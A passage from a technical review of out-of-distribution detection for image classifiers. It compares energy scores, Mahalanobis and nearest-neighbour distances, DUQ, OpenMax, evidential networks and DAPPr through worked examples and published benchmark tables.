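| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
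| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

The energy score accepted fewer unfamiliar images than softmax on every test set at the 95% setting. But its average AUROC was only about one point higher, and it ranked textures and house numbers slightly worse. The benefit therefore depends on the threshold a system uses.

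Energy scores also have no fixed scale. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) use them to sort unlabelled images into familiar, unfamiliar and uncertain ones, and leave the uncertain ones out of training. They found it hard to fix the two thresholds in advance because the scores are unbounded, so they used quantiles of the scores on labelled images. Typicality always lies between 0 and 1, but a sensible threshold for it also depends on the scores of familiar inputs.

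### Does training make the level of the logits meaningful?

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. The cross-entropy loss for an input of class y is L − z_y, where z_y is the logit for class y and L is the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Training raises z_y and lowers the other logits. Since z_y dominates L on a familiar input, they conclude that training raises L overall.

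This explains why the score often works, but it doesn't make L a measure of density, because the loss doesn't depend on the common level of the logits. In the Gaussian mixture with centres at 0 and 4, the squared logits, −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2, and the linear logits, 0 and 4x − 8, give the same probabilities but very different energy scores:

| Input | Probability of the cluster at 0 | Energy score, squared logits | Energy score, linear logits |
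|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1.31 | 0.69 |
| −20 | Almost 1 | −200 | 0.00 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | −4,608 | 392 |

With squared logits, the energy score is the mixture's log density, apart from a constant, and clearly flags both distant inputs. With linear logits, the input at −20 scores about the same as the one at 1, and the input at 100 appears far more familiar than either. An ordinary network resembles the linear version in feature space, because its final layer computes logits that are linear in the feature vector.

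Liu and colleagues also tried to set the level directly by fine-tuning the network with a penalty on familiar images whose energy score was too low and on images from an extra collection whose energy score was too high. The average FPR95 fell to 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for an earlier method that fine-tunes the softmax outputs with extra images. However, the penalty controls the logits only on images like those in the extra collection.

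### A separate output for each class

Another way to avoid the sum-to-one rule is to replace softmax with a sigmoid for each class, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training then treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem, with a loss of −ln σ(z) for the correct class and −ln(1 − σ(z)) for every other class. Adding a constant to all the logits now changes the loss, so training fixes their level on the training data. Logits of −8 and −10 give outputs of about 0.0003 and 0.00005, while logits of 12 and 10 both give outputs close to 1.

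Sigmoid outputs therefore look like typicalities, because all can be low at once and several can be high. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) applies this one-against-the-rest approach to classifiers that may receive inputs from unknown classes. But a sigmoid output doesn't necessarily fall with distance from the class prototype. To separate a class at 0 from a class at 4, a linear logit for the class at 0 must decrease as x increases, as 4 − 2x does. The sigmoid output is then 0.98 at the prototype and almost exactly 1 at −20, because the classifier has learned which side of a boundary the class lies on but not where the class ends.

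### Why the score must fall with distance

The same problem affects ReLU networks. As in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the logits far out along a ray are straight-line functions of the scaling factor α. If any logit has a positive slope, the largest logit grows without limit. The energy score grows too, because it is never below the largest logit, and the sigmoid output for the class with the largest logit approaches 1.

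In the earlier example, class A has a logit of 0.2α and class B has a constant logit of 5. At α = 10, the largest logit is 5 and the energy score is 5.05. At α = 100, both scores are about 20. Any threshold on either score that accepts the nearer input therefore also accepts the farther one.

Keeping the level of the logits does help along some rays. Suppose the logits are −0.2α and −0.5α instead. At α = 100 they are −20 and −50, so softmax gives class A a probability of almost 1, while the energy score is −20 and the largest sigmoid output is about two billionths. A system using either the energy score or the largest sigmoid output would defer. Which case applies depends on the input's direction, and the training data may not constrain the slopes in that direction at all.

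In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) call this problem "open space risk", the risk of assigning a known label to inputs far from all the training data. To limit it, a detector must accept inputs only within a bounded region, as a threshold on typicality does. With η = 1 and m = 2, a threshold of 0.1 accepts points within a distance of 3 of a prototype. If the prototypes are at 0 and 4, it accepts the range from −3 to 7. A threshold on the linear logits above accepts everything beyond some point on at least one side.

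Besides being non-normalised, each class's score must therefore fall towards its minimum as the input moves away from that class. Even then, the detector is guaranteed to reject only inputs whose feature vectors are far from every known class. A network can give an unfamiliar image a feature vector close to a known class, which is called feature collapse. No function of distance in feature space can then flag the image as unfamiliar.

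### Mahalanobis distance to class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied distance to networks that were already trained with softmax. They average the last-layer feature vectors of each class to get its mean μ_c. They then subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class and compute one covariance matrix Σ from the results for all classes together. For a new input with feature vector f, the score is

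M = max_c [ −(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) ].

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It is 0 at a class mean and falls without limit as f moves away. Assigning test images to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as using softmax.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to softmax posteriors, so the features of a softmax network might be Gaussian too. But classes with other distributions can have the same posteriors, so softmax posteriors don't reliably imply Gaussian features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of a trained network and found that the classes were not normally distributed. The distance can still be useful without the Gaussian assumption, but it can no longer be interpreted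 exactly as a log density.

Putting the squared distance to the nearest mean into the typicality formula converts the Mahalanobis score to typicality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all classes have the same η, the order of the inputs stays the same, and so do the AUROC and the FPR95. In that case, published values of these metrics for the plain Mahalanobis score also apply to typicality with the same means and covariance.

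This no longer holds if each class has its own width. Suppose the prototype at 0 has η = 1 and the one at 4 has η = 4, with m = 2. The input at −2 is at distance 2 from its nearest prototype and has a typicality of 0.20. The input at 7 is at distance 3 but has a typicality of 0.31. Typicality therefore ranks 7 as more familiar than −2, the reverse of the ranking by plain distance.

Lee and colleagues improved the basic score in two ways. First, they changed every pixel of an input slightly in the direction that raised the score, which in their tests separated familiar and unfamiliar images better. Second, they computed the distance at several layers of the network and added the results with suitable weights. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar images:

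| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| Mahalanobis with changed pixels | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 99.14% | 3.58% |

ODIN, a softmax score that divides the logits by a temperature and changes the input pixels, did better than the plain Mahalanobis score. The often-cited figure of 99% for the Mahalanobis method therefore owes much to what was added to the plain score. The layer weights, for example, came from a detector trained on validation samples. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, point out that this tuning used OOD samples, which a deployed system would not normally have.

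The result with changed pixels carries over to typicality, because the change to each pixel depends only on whether the score rises or falls with that pixel, not on how fast. Adding typicalities from different layers can rank inputs differently from adding distances, so the results with several layers do not carry over.

### Kernel outputs learned with the network

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) builds the distance into the classifier. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, remove the softmax layer and give each class a centroid e_c and a matrix W_c. The output for class c is

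K_c = exp( −‖W_c f − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) ),

where n is the length of the centroid vector and σ is a length scale that all the classes share. The network predicts the class with the largest output and uses that output as its confidence.

This is the exponential form of typicality, exp(−d²/η), where d² is the average squared difference per coordinate and η = 2σ². With the chosen σ = 0.1, η is 0.02. An average squared difference of 0.01 then gives an output of 0.61, while 0.1 gives 0.007. The outputs don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero.

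DUQ differs from possibilistic clustering mainly in how it learns. Each centroid is a running average of the transformed features of its class, and the network adjusts those features at the same time. DUQ uses the loss for separate sigmoid outputs, with K_c in place of σ(z). Unlike the possibilistic c-means objective, this loss penalises a high output for a wrong class, which discourages the centroids from coinciding.

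An extra penalty keeps the outputs sensitive to changes in the input, to guard against feature collapse. Its effect on detection was large in one of two tests:

| Method | Clothing (FashionMNIST) against digits (MNIST), AUROC | CIFAR-10 against house numbers (SVHN), AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 84.3% | 90.6% |
| Five softmax networks together | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.8% | 86.1% |
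| DUQ with the penalty | 95.5% | 92.7% |

On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than an ordinary softmax network, even though its outputs fall with distance in feature space. With the penalty it did better than the softmax network, but the penalty lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes by about one percentage point, and training took roughly five times as long as for a single softmax network. DUQ's advantage is clearer on the digits test, although a method based on generative models, which needs much more computation, reached 99.4% on that test.

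Van Amersfoort and colleagues also mixed familiar and unfamiliar test images, discarded those with the lowest confidence, and measured accuracy on the rest. DUQ was more accurate than five softmax networks on clothing mixed with digits, and about as accurate on CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers. They acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A point between two centroids can have low outputs for both, just as the point at 2 has a typicality of 0.2 for both clusters.

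DUQ has proved harder to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network, ResNet-50, did not produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify changes in its input. They eventually trained the whole network, but its results were less stable than those of a later method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU).

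DDU fits a Gaussian to each class in the feature space of a trained network. It uses the density of the features to detect unfamiliar inputs and the spread of the softmax probabilities to detect ambiguous ones. *probly* (2026), a software package for uncertainty methods, includes DUQ, with its original length scale of 0.1, and DDU. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as attractive when a system has to answer quickly, but adds that their reliability depends on the network's architecture and training.

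### Distance to the nearest training examples

The mean of a class's feature vectors may represent the class poorly if the vectors form several groups or a curved shape. Sun and colleagues avoid this by comparing a new input with individual training examples. They scale every feature vector to length 1 and find the distance r from the new vector to its k-th nearest training vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The score is −r, and they set the threshold so that the detector accepts, for example, 95% of familiar inputs.

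Here every training example acts as a small prototype. The score is a single number computed without labels, so another part of the system has to choose the class. Converting r to 1/(1 + r²/η) would put the score on the same scale as typicality without changing the ranking. Searching for neighbours within each class separately would give one degree per class.

Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 removes information about their length, so the score measures only how unusual their direction is. For example, (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8) and get the same score. The score therefore doesn't rise as a vector gets longer in a fixed direction, but it doesn't fall either. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that scaling was essential to good performance and that nearest-neighbour distance worked poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier.

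### When logits measure distance

Scaling features to length 1 also removes most of the difference between logits and distances. If the feature vector f and the class direction μ_c both have length 1, then ‖f − μ_c‖² = 2 − 2μ_cᵀf. A logit of μ_cᵀf/τ, where τ is a temperature, therefore gives

exp(μ_cᵀf/τ) = exp(1/τ) × exp(−‖f − μ_c‖²/(2τ)).

Apart from the constant exp(1/τ), this is exponential typicality with η = 2τ. A higher logit now always means a smaller distance.

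Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use this arrangement to give the energy score an exact meaning. They assume that each class's vectors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, and that all classes are equally common and equally concentrated. Under those assumptions, τ times the logarithm of the summed exponentials equals τ times the log density plus a constant. The result applies only to networks trained with vectors of length 1, so it does not justify the energy score on an ordinary network. Like the nearest-neighbour score, this version of the energy score ignores the feature vector's original length.

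### OpenMax

In OpenMax, Bendale and Boult average the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images in each class. For a new image, they measure the distance from its logit vector to the averages of its highest-scoring classes. A logit far above its usual value therefore makes an image look unusual, as does one far below. If a class normally has a logit of 15, an input with a logit of 60 for that class is very familiar by the energy score but far from the class average.

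To turn distance into a probability of being an outlier, they fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest training distances of each class (the 20 largest in their experiments). Beyond a starting distance s, one minus this probability has the form exp(−((d − s)/λ)^κ), where the fit sets s, λ and κ. With s = 0 and κ = 2, it equals the exponential typicality with η = λ². The fit thus bases each class's width on its least typical members rather than its average spread.

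OpenMax then reduces the logits of the top classes according to their outlier probabilities and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. For example, if a class has a logit of 10 and an outlier probability of 0.9, OpenMax lowers the logit to 1 and adds 9 to the unknown class. With an outlier probability of 0.1, it lowers the logit only to 9. Taken literally, the paper's formula reduces logits most for inputs near the class, which contradicts the method's stated purpose.

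Finally, softmax normalises all the logits, including the unknown one, so the outputs sum to one again. However, the unknown class preserves information about distance that ordinary softmax would discard. The system rejects an input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the network's 1,000 ImageNet classes, 15,000 from other classes, and 15,000 artificial images designed to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax threshold did. It worked especially well on the artificial images, which raise one logit without reproducing the usual pattern in the others. Unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as another kind of shark, remained difficult. AlexNet is long out of date, so the experiment mainly shows that using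 distance can correct some confident mistakes.

### Comparisons across data sets

Sun and colleagues compared four scores on the same kind of CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the FPR95, so lower is better:

| Unfamiliar images | Largest softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.66% | 54.41% | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| LSUN, cropped | 45.21% | 10.19% | 67.73% | 18.50% |
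| iSUN (scenes) | 54.57% | 27.52% | 6.02% | 24.68% |
| Textures | 66.45% | 55.23% | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 62.46% | 42.77% | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 57.67% | 38.02% | 37.94% | 29.15% |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance had almost the same average but differed by more than 57 points on cropped LSUN images. Mahalanobis distance performed best on three test sets and worst on the other two. The nearest-neighbour score had the lowest average but was not the best on any set.

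Errors fell further with supervised contrastive training, which pulls the feature vectors of each class together. The average FPR95 was 11.07% for nearest neighbours and 16.52% for a Mahalanobis method. Those networks also trained for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of 100, so the contrastive loss may not explain the whole improvement. Even with this training, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 38.83% of the images from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set.

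On ImageNet, the distance-based score did much worse. Burapacheep and Li followed the OpenOOD v1.5 setup of Zhang and colleagues, with a ResNet-50. The far-OOD figures are averages over iNaturalist (images of plants and animals), a set of textures, and OpenImage-O, a varied set of images. The near-OOD set, NINCO, excludes images that belong to known classes.

| Score | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 |
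|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 85.25% | 51.45% | 79.95% | 56.87% |
| ODIN | 88.76% | 44.02% | 77.77% | 68.13% |
| Energy | 89.92% | 38.39% | 79.70% | 60.58% |
| Mahalanobis | 61.63% | 62.91% | 62.38% | 78.83% |

On OpenImage-O, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 51.96%, barely better than guessing. The energy score beat softmax on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD ones. A score that must fall with distance can therefore perform much worse than one without this constraint if distances in feature space don't reflect what makes an image unfamiliar. Later corrections to the Mahalanobis distance partly address this problem.

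Tajwar and colleagues tested whether any score was consistently best. They ran four methods on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets, with the same network architecture and no tuning on OOD images. Mahalanobis distance beat the largest softmax probability on AUROC for 14 pairs and beat ODIN for 12. When they trained the networks on only 10% of the data, it beat them for only seven and three pairs, respectively. They attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few examples.

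Their fourth method, Pairwise OOD Detection (POD), is closer to plain Euclidean typicality. It averages the squared distances from the input to a sample of training images in each class and takes the smallest average. This average equals the squared distance to the sample mean plus the sample's spread. If all classes have the same spread, POD ranks inputs exactly as typicality with a common width does. If the spreads differ, a larger spread increases a class's average distance in POD, whereas a larger width raises typicality.

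POD beat softmax on 13 of the 16 pairs, both with all the training data and with 10% of it. It beat Mahalanobis distance on only four pairs with all the data, but on ten with 10%. A distance simpler than Mahalanobis may therefore be safer when examples are scarce. POD is based on Siamese networks, which compare two inputs at a time, so its results may not apply to the features of every ordinary classifier.

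Two artificial examples in the same paper show why the ranking of methods changes. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. Distance to the nearest training point detects them with an AUROC of 100%, while the largest softmax probability scores 0%. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, and a few unusual training points lie near them. Here the largest softmax probability scores 100% and distance scores 32.5%. Both classifiers label every familiar test point correctly in both examples, so accuracy does not reveal either failure.

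*Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports similar blind spots in a test with two crescent-shaped classes and three groups of outliers. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar points, softmax detected 60.91% of the outliers and missed a group far from the data. Mahalanobis distance from the training data as a whole detected 39.09%, missing outliers near individual classes and near the boundary. A combination of four measures detected 99.55%. On real images, a similar combination detected 85.90% of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 72.89% for Mahalanobis distance, but it did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance in some other tests.

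*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that neither logits nor feature distances directly measure whether an input came from a new source. Logits measure how strongly the input supports the known classes, and distances measure how unusual its features are. An unusual photograph of a known class can therefore have a low score, while an input from a new class can have a high one if it shares features with a known class.

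These comparisons all use image classifiers or small artificial data sets, and most of the measurements date from before 2025. The comparisons don't establish how distance scores behave on the internal representations of language models. Lu and colleagues list separate 2023 and 2024 surveys of OOD detection in natural language processing.

None of the experiments computed possibilistic typicality under that name, but some tested closely related scores. DUQ's outputs have the same exponential form as typicality, and plain Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs the same way as typicality with the same means and covariance. The poor ImageNet results for Mahalanobis distance are therefore also evidence against a simple version of typicality. The experiments do not show whether possibilistic clustering would do better by finding prototypes that outliers barely move, or by giving each class its own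 width.

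## Networks that output evidence or possibility instead of probability

Some networks output a positive number α_k for each class instead of softmax probabilities, and these numbers need not sum to one. Their proportions give the class probabilities, and their total, α_0, is meant to measure how much evidence supports the prediction. A low total could therefore flag an unfamiliar input. However, the usual training losses control the total only on the training inputs, so it need not be low on inputs far from them.

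### Evidence as a Dirichlet distribution

The numbers α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The average probability of class k is α_k/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α_k. For the same averages, a larger α_0 concentrates the distribution more tightly around them.

With two classes, (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give each class a probability of one half, but the 95% interval for the first class's probability runs from 0.09 to 0.91 under (2, 2) and from 0.45 to 0.55 under (200, 200). If we start from (1, 1), where all probabilities are equally likely, and add one to a class's number each time we observe its label, (2, 2) reflects two labels and (200, 200) reflects 398.

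An ambiguous but familiar input should therefore get an output like (200, 200), and an unfamiliar one an output like (2, 2). Softmax would give 0.5 and 0.5 for both. A common measure of uncertainty from lack of knowledge is K/α_0, where K is the number of classes and α_0 is the sum of the outputs. It is 0.005 for (200, 200) and 0.5 for (2, 2).

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced evidential deep learning (EDL) in 2018 to train such networks from ordinary labels. Their loss averages the squared error of the class probabilities over the Dirichlet distribution and adds a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the flat distribution (1, …, 1). Prior networks, a related method from the same year, also train on unfamiliar inputs, with the flat distribution as the target for those inputs.

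### Labels do not show how uncertain a network should be

A training label gives an input's class, but not how much evidence a network should output for that input. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, illustrate this with a coin. If half of the tosses are heads and the predicted probability of heads follows a beta distribution with mean 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25 plus the distribution's variance. This gives 0.30 for parameters (2, 2) and 0.2506 for (200, 200), whether there were ten tosses or ten thousand. Without an added penalty, the loss is lowest when the distribution expresses complete certainty that the probability is 0.5.

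The penalty prevents this but makes the result depend on λ. Unlike a Bayesian prior, the penalty is applied to each training example, so it does not lose influence as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues argue that a large λ leaves uncertainty that no amount of data removes, while a small λ produces certainty from very little data. The result also depends on the coin's bias. If the coin is fair, concentrating the distribution around one half barely improves the predictions, so a flat output may be optimal even when the probability is known exactly.

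Their simulation measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution). For a fair coin and λ = 0.00001, uncertainty was 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000. With λ = 10, it was 9.96 after 10 tosses and 4.87 after 100,000. It was also 4.87 after 1,000 tosses with λ = 0.1, where the ratio of tosses to λ is the same, and other results with matching ratios were similarly close. A single penalty for the whole sample would produce this pattern. The simulation therefore shows how strongly λ affects the result, but probably not the effect of penalising each example separately.

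Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several of these losses teach a network in the limit of unlimited data and a perfect fit. The output for each input approaches

α_k = 1 + η_k/λ,

where η_k is the true probability of class k for that input. With λ = 0.01, a clear input gets (101, 1) and a perfectly ambiguous one gets (51, 51). The total is 102 in both cases because the user chose λ, not because the network saw 100 relevant examples. In experiments with training sets of different sizes, accuracy rose with more data but the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant.

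Shen and colleagues also found an error in the proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a completely certain distribution as 0 when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive λ rules out complete certainty. The broader criticism still holds, because the new analysis shows that λ determines the reported uncertainty.

### What remains useful for detection

Like softmax confidence, α_0 can be wrong as a measurement and still help detect unfamiliar inputs, as long as it is lower for them than for familiar ones. Shen and colleagues therefore interpret these networks as detectors that work much like the energy score. If α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit, ln α_0 is exactly the energy score. On CIFAR-10, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raised the target total for familiar inputs from about 20 to about 10,000.

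Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, compute the evidence differently because a direct network output can take any value on an unseen input. They use

α_k = 1 + N_k × p(f | k),

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k and p(f | k) is the estimated density of that class at the feature vector f. Suppose classes centred at 0 and 4 each have 100 training examples and a variance of 1. The input at 1 gets (25.2, 1.4), the ambiguous input at 2 gets (6.4, 6.4), and the distant input at −20 gets (1, 1). Evidence now has to fall far from the data in feature space, provided that the estimated densities do. In practice, Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage over direct outputs on real images, and they report that the density models can perform poorly even in a moderate number of dimensions.

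Their own remedy is to include uncertainty about the network's weights. They train several networks on random samples of the training data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This approximates an ideal distribution proposed in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). The resulting network was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar images and mistakes, with the clearest gains on CIFAR-100, and its uncertainty fell as the training set grew. It still needs only one network at test time, but training takes more computation.

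### DAPPr: from possible weights to possible predictions

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes another approach, DAPPr (Dirichlet-approximated possibilistic posterior predictions). It builds on a possibilistic version of Bayes' rule. *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) proves counterparts of several standard results about Bayesian inference for this version of the rule.

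DAPPr's possibility functions always have a maximum of exactly 1, and if nothing is known, every candidate has a possibility of 1. The first candidates are the weights of an ordinary classifier. If L(θ) is the total training loss with weights θ, and L_min is the lowest achievable loss, the possibility of θ is

exp(L_min − L(θ)).

Weights that fit the training data as well as the best ones have a possibility of 1. Weights whose total loss is higher by 1 have a possibility of 0.37, and those whose loss is higher by 5 have a possibility of 0.007. These possibilities form the posterior over the weights.

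The next step is to project this posterior onto the predictions for one input. For a list of class probabilities p, DAPPr finds all the weights that would produce p and takes the highest possibility among them (formally, the supremum). A Bayesian method would average over all the weights instead. Finding the best weights for every p is still impractical, so a second network learns to approximate the result with a Dirichlet possibility function:

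g(p) = Π_k (p_k / (α_k/α_0))^α_k.

This function is 1 at the prediction p_k = α_k/α_0 and falls as p moves away from it. At p = (0.7, 0.3), it is 0.71 when α = (2, 2) but only 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ when α = (200, 200). The total α_0 therefore still determines how narrow the function is.

Training compares g with the projected posterior g* by finding the largest value of ln(g/g*) over all predictions. This measure is zero if g never exceeds g*, so it penalises g for assigning too much possibility but not for being too narrow.

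### The capacity assumption

To avoid computing g*, Ni and colleagues assume that the classifier is flexible enough to give any prediction for one training input without fitting the others worse. The possibility of a prediction then depends only on that input's own label, and with cross-entropy loss it equals the probability that the prediction gives to the correct class. For example, if the first class is correct, the prediction (0.7, 0.3) has a possibility of 0.7. In Dirichlet form, the target possibility function is (1, 0), the evidence of a single label.

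They checked the assumption on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. For each training image, they fine-tuned the network for three epochs with the image's true label, and again with random class probabilities instead. The total loss on the other images differed by around 0.25 out of about 320. But possibility depends on the absolute difference, and a change of 0.25 multiplies the possibility by 0.78 or 1.28. The approximation is reasonable for these training images, though less exact than it looks when the difference is compared with 320.

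The assumption also removes the influence of the other training examples from the target, so, as in evidential deep learning (EDL), the target for a training input no longer depends on the size of the training set. DAPPr's reported uncertainty nevertheless fell steadily as Ni and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-100 training set, while EDL's sometimes rose. This experimental result is useful, but it does not follow from the simplified target.

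The same assumption would make every prediction fully possible for any input outside the training set. That would be a good result for random noise, but it would also apply to a new photograph of a familiar class, so any difference between the two must come from how the trained network generalises.

### The loss and its regulariser

The simplified target makes it possible to calculate where g exceeds g* most. With y equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this happens at

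p̃ = (α − y)/(α_0 − 1).

DAPPr then minimises ln g(p̃), treating p̃ as fixed during each update. Suppose the output is (2, 2) and the first class is correct. Then p̃ is (1/3, 2/3), where g is 0.79 and the target is 0.33. The derivative of the loss with respect to α_k is ln(p̃_k / (α_k/α_0)), which is −0.41 for the correct class and 0.29 for the other, so training raises α_1 and lowers α_2. The signs are the same for every output with all α_k above 1, so the loss never sets an upper limit on evidence for the correct class, although the gradient that raises this evidence shrinks as it grows.

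Calculating p̃ requires α_k to be above 1, so the network uses α_k = softplus(z_k) + 1, where softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(z)). Softplus is close to zero for very negative logits and close to z for large positive ones.

A regulariser adds λ times the sum of α_k² over the wrong classes to the loss. Ni and colleagues introduce it to stop g from becoming arbitrarily narrow, but it limits only the evidence for wrong classes. It also lowers the evidence for ambiguous inputs. Suppose two classes are equally common among inputs the network cannot tell apart. With λ = 0.005, the value used for CIFAR-100, the original loss and the regulariser balance at α of about (3.3, 3.3), however many such inputs there are. These inputs would never get (200, 200), so a low total in DAPPr can mean either ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

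### Does the evidence fall far from the data?

Nothing in DAPPr's loss or output formula forces the evidence to fall far from the training data. The loss covers only labelled training inputs, and α_k = softplus(z_k) + 1 has a lower limit but no upper one. In a ReLU network, the logits eventually follow straight lines along a ray. With the earlier logits of 0.2s for class A and a constant 5 for class B, where s is the scaling factor, the evidence grows with distance:

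| Scaling factor s | Logits | Dirichlet parameters | Total α_0 | Uncertainty K/α_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 5 | 3.1 and 6.0 | 9.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 20 and 5 | 21.0 and 6.0 | 27.0 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 200 and 5 | 201.0 and 6.0 | 207.0 | 0.01 |

If the logits were −0.2s and −0.5s instead, both parameters would fall to 1 and the uncertainty would reach its maximum of 1. The outcome depends on the direction of the ray, as it does for the energy score. Using softplus instead of an exponential slows the growth of false evidence but does not stop it.

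A smaller problem is that DAPPr cannot represent total ignorance, which requires α_0 = 0 in possibility theory, because its α_0 is always above K. With two classes, the lower limit of the parameters is (1, 1). At that limit, the prediction (0.9, 0.1) has a possibility of only 0.36, whereas under total ignorance every prediction should have a possibility of 1. In evidential deep learning, the same parameters describe a flat distribution because a Dirichlet probability density has a different formula.

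Replacing each logit with a score that falls with distance from the class's prototype, as in DUQ, would correct the behaviour far from all the prototypes. For example, if z_k = b − d_k², where b is a constant and d_k is the distance in feature space from the prototype of class k, every α_k falls to 1 as all the distances grow.

### Possibility over predictions and typicality over inputs

DAPPr's possibility function and the typicality of possibilistic clustering both have a maximum of 1, but typicality measures how well different inputs fit one class, while DAPPr's function measures which predictions remain possible for one input. An unfamiliar input should have low typicality for every class but high possibility for many different predictions.

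The input at −20 has a typicality close to 0 for both classes. An ideal possibility function over predictions would be close to 1 everywhere for this input, because the data rule out neither (0.9, 0.1) nor (0.1, 0.9). With DAPPr, the function's maximum is 1 for every input, so a system that flags inputs with a low maximum would never flag any. The system has to use the function's width instead, which DAPPr measures with K/α_0.

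A possibility distribution can also be defined over the classes. *Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data* (Baaj and Marquis, 2026) uses such distributions as training labels when annotators are unsure. One standard conversion turns probabilities of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of nine others into possibilities of 1 for the first class and 0.1 for each of the others. The classifier trained on these labels still uses softmax to output probabilities.

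| Measure | Held fixed | Varies | Where it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | One class | The input | At the class prototype |
| DAPPr's possibility function | One input | The list of class probabilities | At the network's prediction |
| Possibility labels of Baaj and Marquis | One training example | The class | At one or more classes |

### Detection results

Ni and colleagues tested DAPPr on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with K/α_0 as the detection score. The table shows the AUPR with familiar images as the positive class. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five training runs. MC dropout averages the predictions one network makes with different random parts switched off, and an ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet in EDL with a more flexible distribution.

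| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 51.39 ± 0.1% | 45.57 ± 1.0% | 71.83 ± 2.0% | 74.93 ± 0.6% |
| DUQ | 86.62 ± 3.1% | 85.28 ± 0.6% | 64.90 ± 5.8% | 71.64 ± 0.5% |
| EDL | 79.12 ± 3.7% | 84.18 ± 0.7% | 56.21 ± 3.1% | 70.13 ± 2.0% |
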